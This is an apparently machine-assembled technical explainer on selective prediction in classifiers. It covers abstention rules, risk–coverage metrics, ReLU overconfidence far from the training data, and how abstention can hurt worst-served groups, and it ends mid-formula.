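# Why selective prediction fails: confident errors and unfamiliar cases that are easy

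## How a model decides when to abstain, and how the decision is scored

In selective prediction, a machine-learning model answers some inputs and abstains on the rest, usually so that a person can deal with them. Chi-Keung Chow analysed the idea for character-reading machines in 1957, and in 1970 he published a theory based on penalties for errors and abstentions, which most later work builds on. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the idea to deep neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition, and showed how to choose a cut-off for abstaining that gives a statistical guarantee on the error rate.

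A clinic that receives a hundred chest X-rays a day might use a model to label each scan healthy or diseased and score how much the label can be trusted. Scans with high scores skip review, and the rest go to a radiologist. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) describes two benefits: doctors save effort on the clear cases, and the clinic avoids liability for mistakes on the doubtful ones. These benefits depend on wrong labels getting lower scores than right ones, so that the radiologist sees the mistakes. If some wrong labels get high scores, nobody reviews those scans, and the clinic has less protection than it believes.

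### The rule and what it trades

The number is a *confidence score*: any quantity that ranks predictions from least to most trustworthy. A score and a threshold together make an *abstention rule*. Write s(x) for the score of input x and t for the threshold. The model answers when s(x) ≥ t and abstains otherwise. Two quantities describe what the clinic gets:

coverage = answered cases ÷ all cases

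selective risk = wrong answers ÷ answered cases

If the model answers 70 of the hundred scans and gets 7 of those wrong, coverage is 0.7 and selective risk is 0.1. Raising the threshold lowers coverage. Whether it also lowers risk depends on the score, and a curve of risk against coverage shows how risk changes as coverage falls. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots this curve for a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. The network erred on about 29% of the images when it answered everything, and on about 6% of the half with the highest confidence when it answered only those. A perfect score, which would rank every error below every correct answer, would have reduced the risk to zero at a coverage of 0.71, the network's accuracy.

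### Where to cut: Chow's rule

Chow's answer to the question of where the threshold belongs starts from costs. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer nothing, and an abstention c. If the model's preferred class has probability p of being correct, answering costs 1 − p on average. The model should therefore abstain when 1 − p exceeds c, which means that it should answer only when p is above 1 − c. (When the two costs are equal, either choice will do.)

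*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-class case with c = 0.2, as if the penalty for referring a scan were a fifth of the penalty for misreading it. The model then answers only when the probability of its preferred class is above 0.8. It makes the same decision whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. If c is 0.5 or more, a two-class model never abstains, because its preferred class always has a probability of at least one half. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a many-class version that has the same form and lets c vary between inputs, so that a referral at night, say, can carry a larger penalty than one at noon. When errors differ in seriousness, as a missed tumour and a false alarm do, the rule compares c with the expected penalty of the best available answer instead of with 1 − p.

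Few clinics can put a number on c, the penalty for abstaining relative to an error. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot, where setting c means deciding how bad it is to hand control back to the driver compared with a crash. Two other formulations don't require c. A clinic can cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three formulations lead to the same strategy, in which the model ranks inputs by the expected loss from answering them, answers those below a threshold, and abstains on those above it. The formulations differ only in where they set the threshold and how they treat ties at it.

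This result means that a confidence score only has to put inputs in the same order as their true expected cost, and does not have to be a probability. Chow's rule assumes that we know the probabilities that determine this order. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Giorgio Fumera and colleagues in which the rule did poorly when the estimated probabilities contained sizeable errors. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real images, so every practical score is a stand-in for them.

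### Two families of score

The cheaper stand-ins come from the model's output. An image classifier ends by computing one raw number z(k) for each class k, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into positive values that sum to one:

p(k) = exp z(k) ÷ [exp z(1) + exp z(2) + … + exp z(K)]

The largest of these values, the *maximum softmax probability*, is the standard confidence score. A closely related score is the entropy, −Σ p(k) log p(k), which is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread evenly across classes. With two classes, the two scores rank inputs identically. With ten, they gave almost the same results in an experiment in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) on a standard set of small photographs.

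Both scores assume that a model is more likely to be wrong when its output is divided between classes. Liang and colleagues point out that this treats softmax values as good approximations of the true class probabilities, which they often are not. Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that the scores order predictions correctly, whatever the values mean. Even this weaker assumption can fail, because a softmax classifier distributes all of its probability over the classes it was trained on. A classifier for apes and bears that receives a photograph of a house number must still divide its output between ape and bear, and nothing in the formula prevents it from strongly favoring one.

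Scores in the other family use the network's features, the long list of numbers into which it has turned the image before the final layer. *Feature distance* is how far this list lies from those of training examples or other reference images. In a simple version, Gogulapati averaged the 512 standardised features of correctly classified reference images in each class, then took the root-mean-square difference between a new image's features and the average for its predicted class. Other versions allow for correlations between features (the Mahalanobis distance) or measure the distance to the nearest individual examples. The assumption is that a model is less reliable on images far from those it has seen. This held on average in Gogulapati's test, where the mean distance was 0.558 for correct predictions and 0.714 for wrong ones. Even with this difference in means, many correct predictions could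 have large distances and many errors small ones.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

Output scores are designed to detect ambiguity, and distance scores to detect novelty. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) treats these as grounds for separate kinds of abstention. An input is ambiguous when it lies near the boundary between classes, like a faint shadow that could be an early infection or nothing. More training data of the same sort would not resolve the ambiguity. An input is novel when it lies far from the training data, and here more data would help. The paper's example is a model that declines to judge patients younger than any it learned from. However, a clinic wants to catch errors, which are not the same as ambiguous or novel inputs.

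An *out-of-distribution input* is one drawn from a different source than the training data. Whether the model is likely to get it wrong depends on what has changed. Under *covariate shift*, the images change but the set of correct labels stays the same. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives examples that include medical images from another scanner or hospital, blurred or noisy pictures, and unseen breeds of a known animal. The model may well classify any of these correctly. Under *new-class shift*, the true class is one the model was never taught, as when the ape-and-bear classifier is shown a meerkat or the house number. Every answer it can give is then wrong, so abstaining is always correct.

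Much research on unfamiliar inputs tests detectors only on new classes, where the classifier is always wrong. Jaeger and colleagues, whose benchmark FD-Shifts covers both new classes and covariate shift, object that such tests reward a detector for flagging outliers whether or not the classifier fails on them. They add that under covariate shift, no exact boundary separates outliers from other inputs. Liang and colleagues note that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss every error the model makes on familiar ones.

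### Scoring the score

A clinic runs at one threshold, but researchers who compare scores want a result that does not depend on one clinic's choice. Geifman and colleagues proposed the area under the risk–coverage curve, or *AURC*. Sort N test cases from most to least confident and let R(k) be the error rate among the first k. Then

AURC = [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(N)] ÷ N

A lower AURC is better. Even with a perfect ranking, AURC is above zero if the model makes any errors, because R(N) is the ordinary error rate. *Excess AURC* is therefore the model's AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same predictions.

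A second measure, *error AUROC*, does not depend on the error rate. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Medical papers often report a figure with a similar name, here called *diagnostic AUC*, which is the chance that a diseased case gets a higher disease score than a healthy one. Diagnostic AUC measures how well a model diagnoses, so a model can score very high on it and still give its few remaining mistakes high confidence.

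Researchers disagree about whether to use AURC or error AUROC, partly because the two measure different things. Error AUROC measures how well confidence scores rank correct predictions above errors, while AURC also reflects the classifier's accuracy. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), which studied 523 image classifiers, prefers error AUROC for comparing models of different accuracy because AURC depends heavily on accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC because it accounts for both the errors and where they fall in the ranking. They point out that some confidence methods alter how the model trains, and a method that makes the model commit extra, easily spotted errors will raise error AUROC while leaving the user worse off.

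Two years later, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), a team that included several of the earlier paper's authors, concluded in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC also has a flaw. They proposed replacing it with *AUGRC*, which divides the number of accepted errors by all N cases instead of by the number of accepted cases, as selective risk does. AUGRC is therefore the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over every possible coverage.

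### Ten predictions, two errors

A small example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a model reads ten scans and gets eight right. In one ordering by confidence, the two errors rank lowest. In another, one error ranks highest and the other ranks lowest.

| Scans answered | Selective risk, both errors last | Selective risk, one error first | Accepted and wrong (share of all ten), both last | Accepted and wrong (share of all ten), one first |
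|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.143 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.031** (AURC) | **0.303** (AURC) | **0.03** (AUGRC) | **0.11** (AUGRC) |

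Accuracy is 80% in both orderings, but excess AURC rises from 0 to 0.272. Error AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5 because the error at the bottom ranks below all eight correct answers and the error at the top ranks above them all. In the third column, a clinic that refers the least confident half of its scans still has a selective risk of 20%, the same as with no referrals. If it refers more than half, the risk goes up.

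AURC has grown almost tenfold and AUGRC not quite fourfold, because the two measures weight an error's rank differently. In AURC, an error at rank r adds 1/k to the selective risk at every coverage from k = r to k = N, so it contributes (1/r + … + 1/N) ÷ N in total. With ten cases, moving an error from second place to first adds 0.1 to AURC, while moving it from ninth to eighth adds 0.0125. In AUGRC, an error adds 1/N at every coverage at which the model accepts it, so it contributes (N − r + 1) ÷ N² in total, and with ten cases each step up the ranking adds 0.01. The difference between the measures grows with the number of cases. Among 10,000 cases, AURC weights an error at the top about fourteen times as heavily as one in the middle, and AUGRC weights it twice as heavily.

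AUGRC also has a direct link to the simpler measures. For large N it equals

(1 − error AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

which is half the chance that two cases drawn at random are either both wrong, or one right and one wrong with the wrong one ranked higher. (For the ten scans the formula gives 0.02 and 0.10. The table's figures are 0.01 higher because a sum over ten steps is coarser than an integral.) It follows that better accuracy or better ranking, with the other held fixed, always improves AUGRC. AURC offers no such assurance. On a set of ten-class photographs Traub and colleagues found that it preferred one confidence method to another that had both higher accuracy and better ranking. The better method lost because of a handful of its 446 errors, which sat at the confident end, and the images behind these errors were ambiguous or carried wrong labels. Across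 six datasets and thirteen scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six.

This alone doesn't justify discarding AURC, because selective risk is what a patient whose scan the model has cleared would want to know, and nobody will catch a confident error. But averaging over coverages also requires a weight for each coverage. Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the expected selective risk when somebody picks the target coverage uniformly at random, which is not how a clinic picks it. AURC gives answering one scan in ten thousand the same weight as answering half of them. Where the plausible range of coverages is known, an average over that range is better, and both Liang and colleagues and Traub and colleagues suggest versions of this.

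### A bad order and a bad cut

To set a threshold, a clinic typically computes the score for a modest batch of labelled scans and picks the value that meets its target for risk or coverage. The rule can then fail because of either the score or the threshold.

In a *threshold failure*, the model still ranks errors below correct answers, but the threshold no longer separates them. Suppose that at the home clinic all correct readings score above 0.9 and all errors score below it. If a new scanner raises every score a little, the errors still rank last, but some of them now score above 0.9 and are accepted. If the scanner lowers the scores instead, the model refuses scans it could read. In both cases, a fresh batch of labelled scans from the new machine is enough to reset the threshold. In a *ranking failure*, errors score above correct answers, and no threshold can separate them. If one error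 ranks first among the ten scans, every threshold that accepts any scan accepts that error, and the lowest achievable selective risk is one in nine.

Field results often mix these two failures. Jaeger and colleagues chose thresholds meant to hold the error rate at 15% on a 100-class photograph task. The thresholds did so on ordinary test images, but the error rate exceeded 15% on corrupted images, by more as the corruption grew. The excess error alone does not show whether the scores shifted across the threshold, became worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, or both, and the remedy depends on which happened.

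A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the cases to which it gives 0.8. Calibration describes groups of cases with the same score, not how well the scores rank individual cases. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and gives 0.8 to every scan is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to distinguish one scan from another. Squaring every confidence value ruins calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged. Jaeger and colleagues therefore treat calibration and ranking as independent requirements, and note that a clinic which sets its threshold on labelled data needs only the ranking.

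A mild version of Gogulapati's experiment occurs in practice. One combined score had a calibration error of 0.019 and an error AUROC of 0.881. Another was slightly less well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.026, but had a higher error AUROC of 0.924. The calibration gap is small enough to be noise, as Gogulapati warns, but the AUROC gap is well outside the sampling variation of the test images. At the least, good calibration did not ensure good ranking.

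An abstention rule can fail in two ways on an unfamiliar input. It can accept a wrong answer, as when a scan comes from an unfamiliar machine or shows a disease the model never learned, and the model mislabels it with a high score. This is a *confident error*, or silent failure. The rule can also reject a correct answer. A scan from a foreign hospital may lie far from the training images in feature space because of its contrast and framing, yet show a collapsed lung so plainly that the model labels it correctly. A rule based on distance still sends this *distant-but-easy case* to the radiologist. In Chow's terms, the accepted error carries a penalty of 1 and the needless referral a penalty of c. The needless referral has the smaller penalty for any single scan, but it can happen on nearly every scan from a foreign hospital.

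## ReLU networks grow more confident far from their training data

A softmax classifier has to divide all of its probability among the classes it knows. A threshold on the maximum softmax probability would catch inputs that look nothing like the training data if the classifier divided its probability evenly for them. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, one of the most common kinds, become highly confident on such inputs instead. If we take almost any input and multiply all its values by a large enough number, the network's confidence in some class comes as close to 1 as we like.

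ReLU networks use the *rectified linear unit*, the function max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

### Why the confidence rises

Each layer of such a network multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds some offsets and applies ReLU to every result. A unit is therefore either on, passing its value along unchanged, or off, passing along zero. Once we fix which units are on, only multiplications and additions remain, and the whole network collapses into a single formula for the raw class scores, or *logits*:

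z(k) = v(k)·x + a(k)

Here v(k) is a row of weights for class k, and a(k) is an offset. When x moves far enough to switch a unit on or off, the rows and offsets change. The network is therefore *piecewise affine*, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and applies one such formula in each. Each region is convex with flat sides, and the number of regions is finite because N units have at most 2^N on-off patterns. This also holds for networks with convolutional or residual layers, average or max pooling, or the "leaky" variant of ReLU.

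As α grows, the points αx move along a ray from the origin through x. A convex region contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region cannot re-enter it. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

In that last region, let k be the class with the largest value of v(k)·x. Its lead over any other class j is

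z(k) − z(j) = α [v(k) − v(j)]·x + a(k) − a(j)

The first term grows in proportion to α, while the second stays fixed. Softmax depends only on such gaps, since p(k) equals 1 ÷ (1 + the sum of exp(−gap) over the other classes). As every gap goes to infinity, p(k) goes to 1.

The theorem requires that no region has two classes with identical rows. If two leading classes shared a row, the gap between their scores would never grow, and they would keep splitting the probability. Even with distinct rows, a tie is possible in a few exact directions, so the theorem covers only "almost any" input. Hein and colleagues consider the requirement of distinct rows very mild. They find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it, unless its output is constant anyway, and a violation would exempt only the inputs in the affected region. Training a network to violate the requirement in every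 outer region would be one way to avoid the problem, but they left open how to do this.

### Temperatures and thresholds

Suppose that a two-class model has a logit gap of 0.5 at x, that x already lies in the last region of its ray, and that the two offsets are equal. The gap at αx is then 0.5α.

| Input | Logit gap | Confidence | Confidence with logits divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
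| 10x | 5 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 20x | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.73 |
| 200x | 100 | above 0.99999 | 0.99995 |

At x the model only slightly favors one class. At 20x it is almost certain, although it has learned nothing about inputs near there. With unequal offsets, confidence still approaches 1 as α grows, but the values along the way differ. If the gap is 0.3α + 0.2, which also equals 0.5 at x, confidence is 0.96 at 10x and 0.998 at 20x. If the gap is 0.6 − 0.1α, the prediction switches to the other class at 6x, and confidence in that class then rises toward 1.

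The last column shows the effect of *temperature scaling*, a common way to correct overconfident models by dividing all logits by a constant. After dividing by 10, an input has to be ten times as far out to reach the same confidence. Any other fixed temperature also just changes the distance at which the model becomes overconfident. With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't even change how the confidence score ranks inputs.

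A stricter threshold helps little. In the example, a threshold of 0.99 starts accepting inputs at about 9.2x and a threshold of 0.9999 at about 18.4x, so tolerating a hundred times less doubt only doubles the distance. This is a ranking failure. Correct answers on ordinary inputs have confidence below 1, so an input far enough out ranks above all of them. If the model mislabels that input, any threshold that rejects it also rejects every ordinary input.

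### A classifier that becomes uncertain far away

Not every classifier behaves like this. In a *radial-basis-function network*, each training example x(i) adds to the logits an amount that dies away with distance:

z(k) = Σ w(k, i) exp(−γ‖x − x(i)‖²)

Far from every example all the logits are close to zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example, and let A be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every class probability lies within ε of 1/K if

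r² ≥ (1/γ) ln[A ÷ ln(1 + Kε)]

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, a distance of about 2.2 is enough to keep every probability between 0.09 and 0.11. Raising A to 1,000 increases that distance only to about 3.0. But any sensible threshold then makes the model abstain on everything far away, including the easy cases.

### Training on noise

Since rescaling the output could not help, Hein and colleagues changed the training. Their *confidence-enhancing data augmentation*, or CEDA, fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalizes the network's highest class probability on each one. The noise consists of scrambled training images and random pixel values, blurred and then restored to full contrast. The stricter *adversarial confidence enhanced training*, or ACET, alters each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale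 from 0 to 1, and penalizes the network's confidence on the altered image.

The table gives the average maximum softmax probability on several sets of images.

| Trained on | Tested on | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | New digits from the same set | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| | Clothing | 0.654 | 0.373 | 0.239 |
| | Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
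| House numbers (SVHN) | New images from the same set | 0.980 | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| | Classrooms | 0.722 | 0.364 | 0.148 |
| Ten-class photographs (CIFAR-10) | New images from the same set | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| | House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| | Photographs of 100 other classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| | Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| | Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

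Neither remedy changed the error rate on the original task by as much as one percentage point. Both taught the photograph model to assign plain noise the ideal probability of one-tenth for each class, but only ACET still worked when the experimenters searched for noise that would fool the model. The benefit carried over to house numbers but not to the other photographs, which look much more like the training images.

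The paper also reports how many unfamiliar images an abstention rule would accept, which these averages do not show. For the plain photograph model, a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images also accepts wrong answers on 78% of the house numbers. CEDA reduces this to 15% and ACET to 12%. For the 100 other classes, the threshold accepts wrong answers on 71% to 72% of the images, whatever the training.

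Another experiment tested the theorem's construction by multiplying random noise images by larger and larger factors until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The plain digit model needed a median factor of only 1.5, and the other three models needed between 8 and 28. ACET raised the median factor to about 3 × 10^15 for digits but only to 45 for the ten-class photographs, and left it unchanged at 9.9 for the 100-class model.

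### Real images cannot be multiplied

Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image multiplied by 20 is usually no longer a valid image. The theorem needs an unbounded input space, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply directly to images. When they clipped the magnified noise back into the valid range, the plain networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images. With ACET, the share was 50% for the house-number model and below 4% for the others. Many valid images can therefore receive unwarranted confidence, but Hein and colleagues constructed these ones, and the theorem does not show how often a scanner or camera would produce one.

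Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argue that scaling up an input is a misleading way to represent unfamiliarity. It is an odd way to make an outlier image, though it is the obvious way when inputs have two dimensions, as in the diagrams that usually illustrate the problem. They ask whether a digit with magnified pixel values should count as unfamiliar. A 7 with brighter ink is still a 7, so a model that grows more confident about it may well be right. The theorem concerns only confidence, and some of the inputs it covers are far from the training data but easy to classify.

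Pearce and colleagues instead describe a network as a filter for the features that separate its training classes. An unrelated image contains few of these features, so its internal representation is weak and softmax confidence falls. To measure how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images, they trained a network on each of five image sets and tested it on the other four. They report a *detection AUROC*, the chance that a familiar image gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one, regardless of whether the answers are right. The entropy of the softmax output averaged 88.4%, and a score based on the density of training features averaged 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to softmax being too confident in the regions between and beyond the training classes, and the remaining 7.4 points to unfamiliar images whose features coincide with those of training images.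 This split assumes that their density estimate is about as good as it could be. If the split is roughly right, the mechanism in the theorem accounts for the smaller part of the failures on such benchmarks.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar pattern on eight datasets of images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions drifted toward the answer a network would give if it had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this answer is the frequency of each class in training, which is usually a low-confidence prediction. They traced the drift to the later layers, where features of unfamiliar inputs shrink and the network's fixed offsets largely determine the output.

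This is consistent with the theorem, because magnifying an input enlarges its features, while rotating it or adding noise tends to shrink them. Kang and colleagues also limit their analysis of ReLU networks to inputs of bounded size, and they found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to mislead the network. Average confidence can fall even when many errors are still made with high confidence. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) reports that standard models still show a long tail of overconfident predictions on clearly unfamiliar images.

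The theorem is more worrying for data without a fixed range, such as the laboratory values in a patient's record. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) showed that, under somewhat stronger conditions on the network's weights, confidence tends to 1 even when only one input value is magnified, as could happen when somebody enters a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms. The paper also extended part of the argument to ensembles, which average several networks, and to dropout, which averages over random deletions of units. Far from the data, the uncertainty scores of these methods settle at fixed levels instead of continuing to rise. Those levels need not indicate near certainty, but the scores can no longer distinguish a strange input from a much stranger one.

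### Adding uncertainty about the weights

An ordinary network has one value for each weight. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over the values and averages its predictions across them. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved for two classes that it helps to do this in the last layer alone, after normal training. If the logit gap has mean m and variance v, the averaged confidence is approximately

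1 ÷ (1 + exp[−m ÷ √(1 + πv/8)])

for positive m. Along a ray, m grows in proportion to α, but v grows in proportion to α², because plausible sets of weights disagree more and more about distant inputs. The ratio therefore levels off, and confidence stops short of 1.

For a model that separates two classes of photographs, this last-layer treatment cut average confidence on noise magnified 100 times from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the ideal 50%. It also cut confidence on ordinary test images from 96.3% to 76.4%, but this matters less if confidence still ranks the cases well, because a clinic can reset its threshold. With ten classes of digits, which the proof does not cover, the last-layer method failed, leaving confidence at 99.9% on noise magnified 2,000 times. A Bayesian treatment of all the layers lowered it to 55.6%. The experimenters had tuned the methods on uniform noise, so the noise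 in these tests was not entirely unfamiliar.

Confidence that stays below 1 could still reach 0.999. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig's second paper of 2020, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, addresses this by adding, in effect, infinitely many ReLU units that increase the variance of the logits without changing their average. The variance then grows like α³, so the ratio shrinks to zero and every class ends up with the same probability.

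### Measuring distance, and learning to abstain

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) attributes this overconfidence to the output layer, whose confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes. An input can be far from every boundary and also far from all the training data. The paper's method, SNGP, replaces the output layer with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose uncertainty here grows with distance from the training examples, much as in a radial-basis network. It also constrains the weights of the earlier layers so that meaningfully different inputs stay apart inside the network. On image and language tasks, SNGP detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as an ensemble and took roughly as much computation to run as one network.

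Liu and colleagues justify spreading the probability evenly across classes outside the training domain by showing that this is the best policy against the worst possible labels there. A clinic that receives mostly easy scans from a foreign hospital does not face the worst case, so this policy leads to needless referrals. Taking distance from the training data into account also does not help with confident errors close to that data.

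Kang and colleagues instead treated abstaining as one of the network's possible answers and trained the network to predict the reward for each. A correct label earned 1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0, which amounts to Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for answering without using the input is −3.5 for any label and 0 for abstaining. As the images grew noisier, the network's predictions drifted toward these values and it abstained more often. The method offers no protection on inputs where this drift doesn't occur.

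### Do transformers behave the same way?

*Transformers*, the networks behind current language models and many image models, differ from the networks in the theorem in two ways. Many use GELU, a smoother function than ReLU that Ulmer and Cinà left as an open case. The larger difference is *layer normalization*, which subtracts the mean from a list of internal values and divides by their spread. Multiplying the whole list by 20 hardly changes the result.

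*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer normalization step anywhere in a fully connected network keeps the network's expected output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. Without that step, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. The proof applies to infinitely wide networks that predict a number, and it depends on how they are trained. The paper also shows that some weights fit the training data well but give unbounded outputs even with the normalization.

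Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, point out that normalization inside a transformer's layers does not bound its output, because residual connections carry an unnormalized copy of the input past each layer. Most transformers normalize just before the output, which does bound it, but bounded outputs can still be badly wrong. The team trained a transformer to continue straight lines from examples. Its mean squared error was 0.000009 on lines like those in training, and 27 when the range of slopes and intercepts was ten times as wide.

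The same argument bounds the logits of a transformer classifier, so its confidence cannot approach 1 in the way the ReLU theorem describes. But the bound may be too loose to prevent very high confidence. A normalized list of 768 values, a common size, can have a length of nearly 28. If the output weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 0.37, the gap between their logits can reach 10, which corresponded to a confidence of 0.99995 in the two-class example.

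Experiments on transformers provide only indirect evidence. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), the medium-sized version of the language model GPT-2 became more confident on ordinary text after normalization was removed, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Kang and colleagues tested a small transformer that rates product reviews, and its predictions grew more cautious on unfamiliar reviews, as those of the image networks did. Neither experiment scaled up its inputs, which can't be done directly with text because every word enters the network as an entry from a fixed table.

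## Bird photographs and chest X-rays: abstention that harms the worst-served group

A model can also be confident and wrong on inputs much like those in its training data. Doctors often treat pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, with a chest drain, so many X-rays that show the fluid also show a drain. A model that has learned to look for the drain will be right about most scans, but it will tend to miss untreated patients, who have the fluid but no drain.

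Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested whether abstention protects such patients. Abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but it did not appreciably improve accuracy for the untreated patients. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, it made the model less accurate on the group for which its accuracy was already lowest.

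### Five datasets with a misleading cue

In each dataset, a cue usually appears with the label but does not determine it, which is called a *spurious correlation*. The experimenters grouped cases by both label and cue, so effusion with a drain and effusion without one are separate groups.

The clearest example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the label is blond or dark hair, and gender is the cue, as background is in Waterbirds. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

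For the chest X-ray task, CheXpert-device, Jones and colleagues chose a subset of a large public collection so that drains and effusion appeared together even more often than in the original. This makes the effect easier to see, but the size of the effect is not an estimate for an ordinary hospital. The other two datasets are text. In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the cue is a mention of a group such as Christians. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the cue is a negation such as "never", which is common in the contradictions.

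### Accuracy as coverage falls

The first two numeric columns below show the accuracies Sagawa and colleagues measured on three of these datasets after standard training, without abstention. The last column describes what Jones and colleagues saw when they raised the threshold on the maximum softmax probability, as they report on the Stanford AI Lab blog.

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst group as coverage falls |
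|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | Gets worse |
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | Rises at some coverages and falls at others, and gains at most 10 points before the lowest, noisy coverages |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | Rises slowly, and reaches 80% only at very low coverage |

The worst groups in CheXpert-device and CivilComments behaved like the one in Waterbirds.

This harm may seem surprising, because abstention raises average accuracy by removing a larger share of errors than of correct answers, and the worst group has more than its share of errors. If errors received similar confidence scores in every group, the worst group's accuracy should rise fastest.

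### Why the wrong answers are the confident ones

A background cue can reverse the confidence ranking within a group, so that a wrong answer gets higher confidence than a correct one. Suppose a land background adds 2 to the logit gap in favor of "landbird", and a waterbird adds between 0 and 3 in favor of "waterbird", depending on how clearly it shows. If a clearly visible waterbird on land adds 2.5, the model classifies it correctly, but with a net gap of only 0.5 and a confidence of 0.62. If a half-hidden one adds 0.5, the model misclassifies it with a gap of 1.5 and a confidence of 0.82. A confidence threshold of 0.7 would therefore reject the correct answer and accept the wrong one.

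On a water background, the model would label the same two birds correctly, with confidences of 0.99 and 0.92. So across the whole dataset, correct answers still tend to score higher than errors, and a curve of average risk against coverage looks good. The ranking fails only when the bird and background don't match.

Jones and colleagues also tried a confidence score based on dropout, and it was overconfident on the worst groups' errors too. This would be expected if the cue is spread widely through the network, because most random deletions of units would then leave it in place.

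### The margin and the one-half rule

To explain the results, Jones and colleagues combined confidence and correctness in one number. In the two-class case, let s be the maximum softmax probability and define the confidence as

κ = ½ ln[s ÷ (1 − s)]

which is 0 when s is one half and grows without limit as s approaches 1. The *margin* M is κ if the prediction is right and −κ if it is wrong, so a confident error has a large negative margin. With a threshold τ on κ, the model gives an accepted right answer when M ≥ τ and an accepted wrong one when M ≤ −τ. It abstains in between. If F is the cumulative distribution of the margin, so that F(m) is the share of cases with a margin of at most m, then accuracy among the answered cases is

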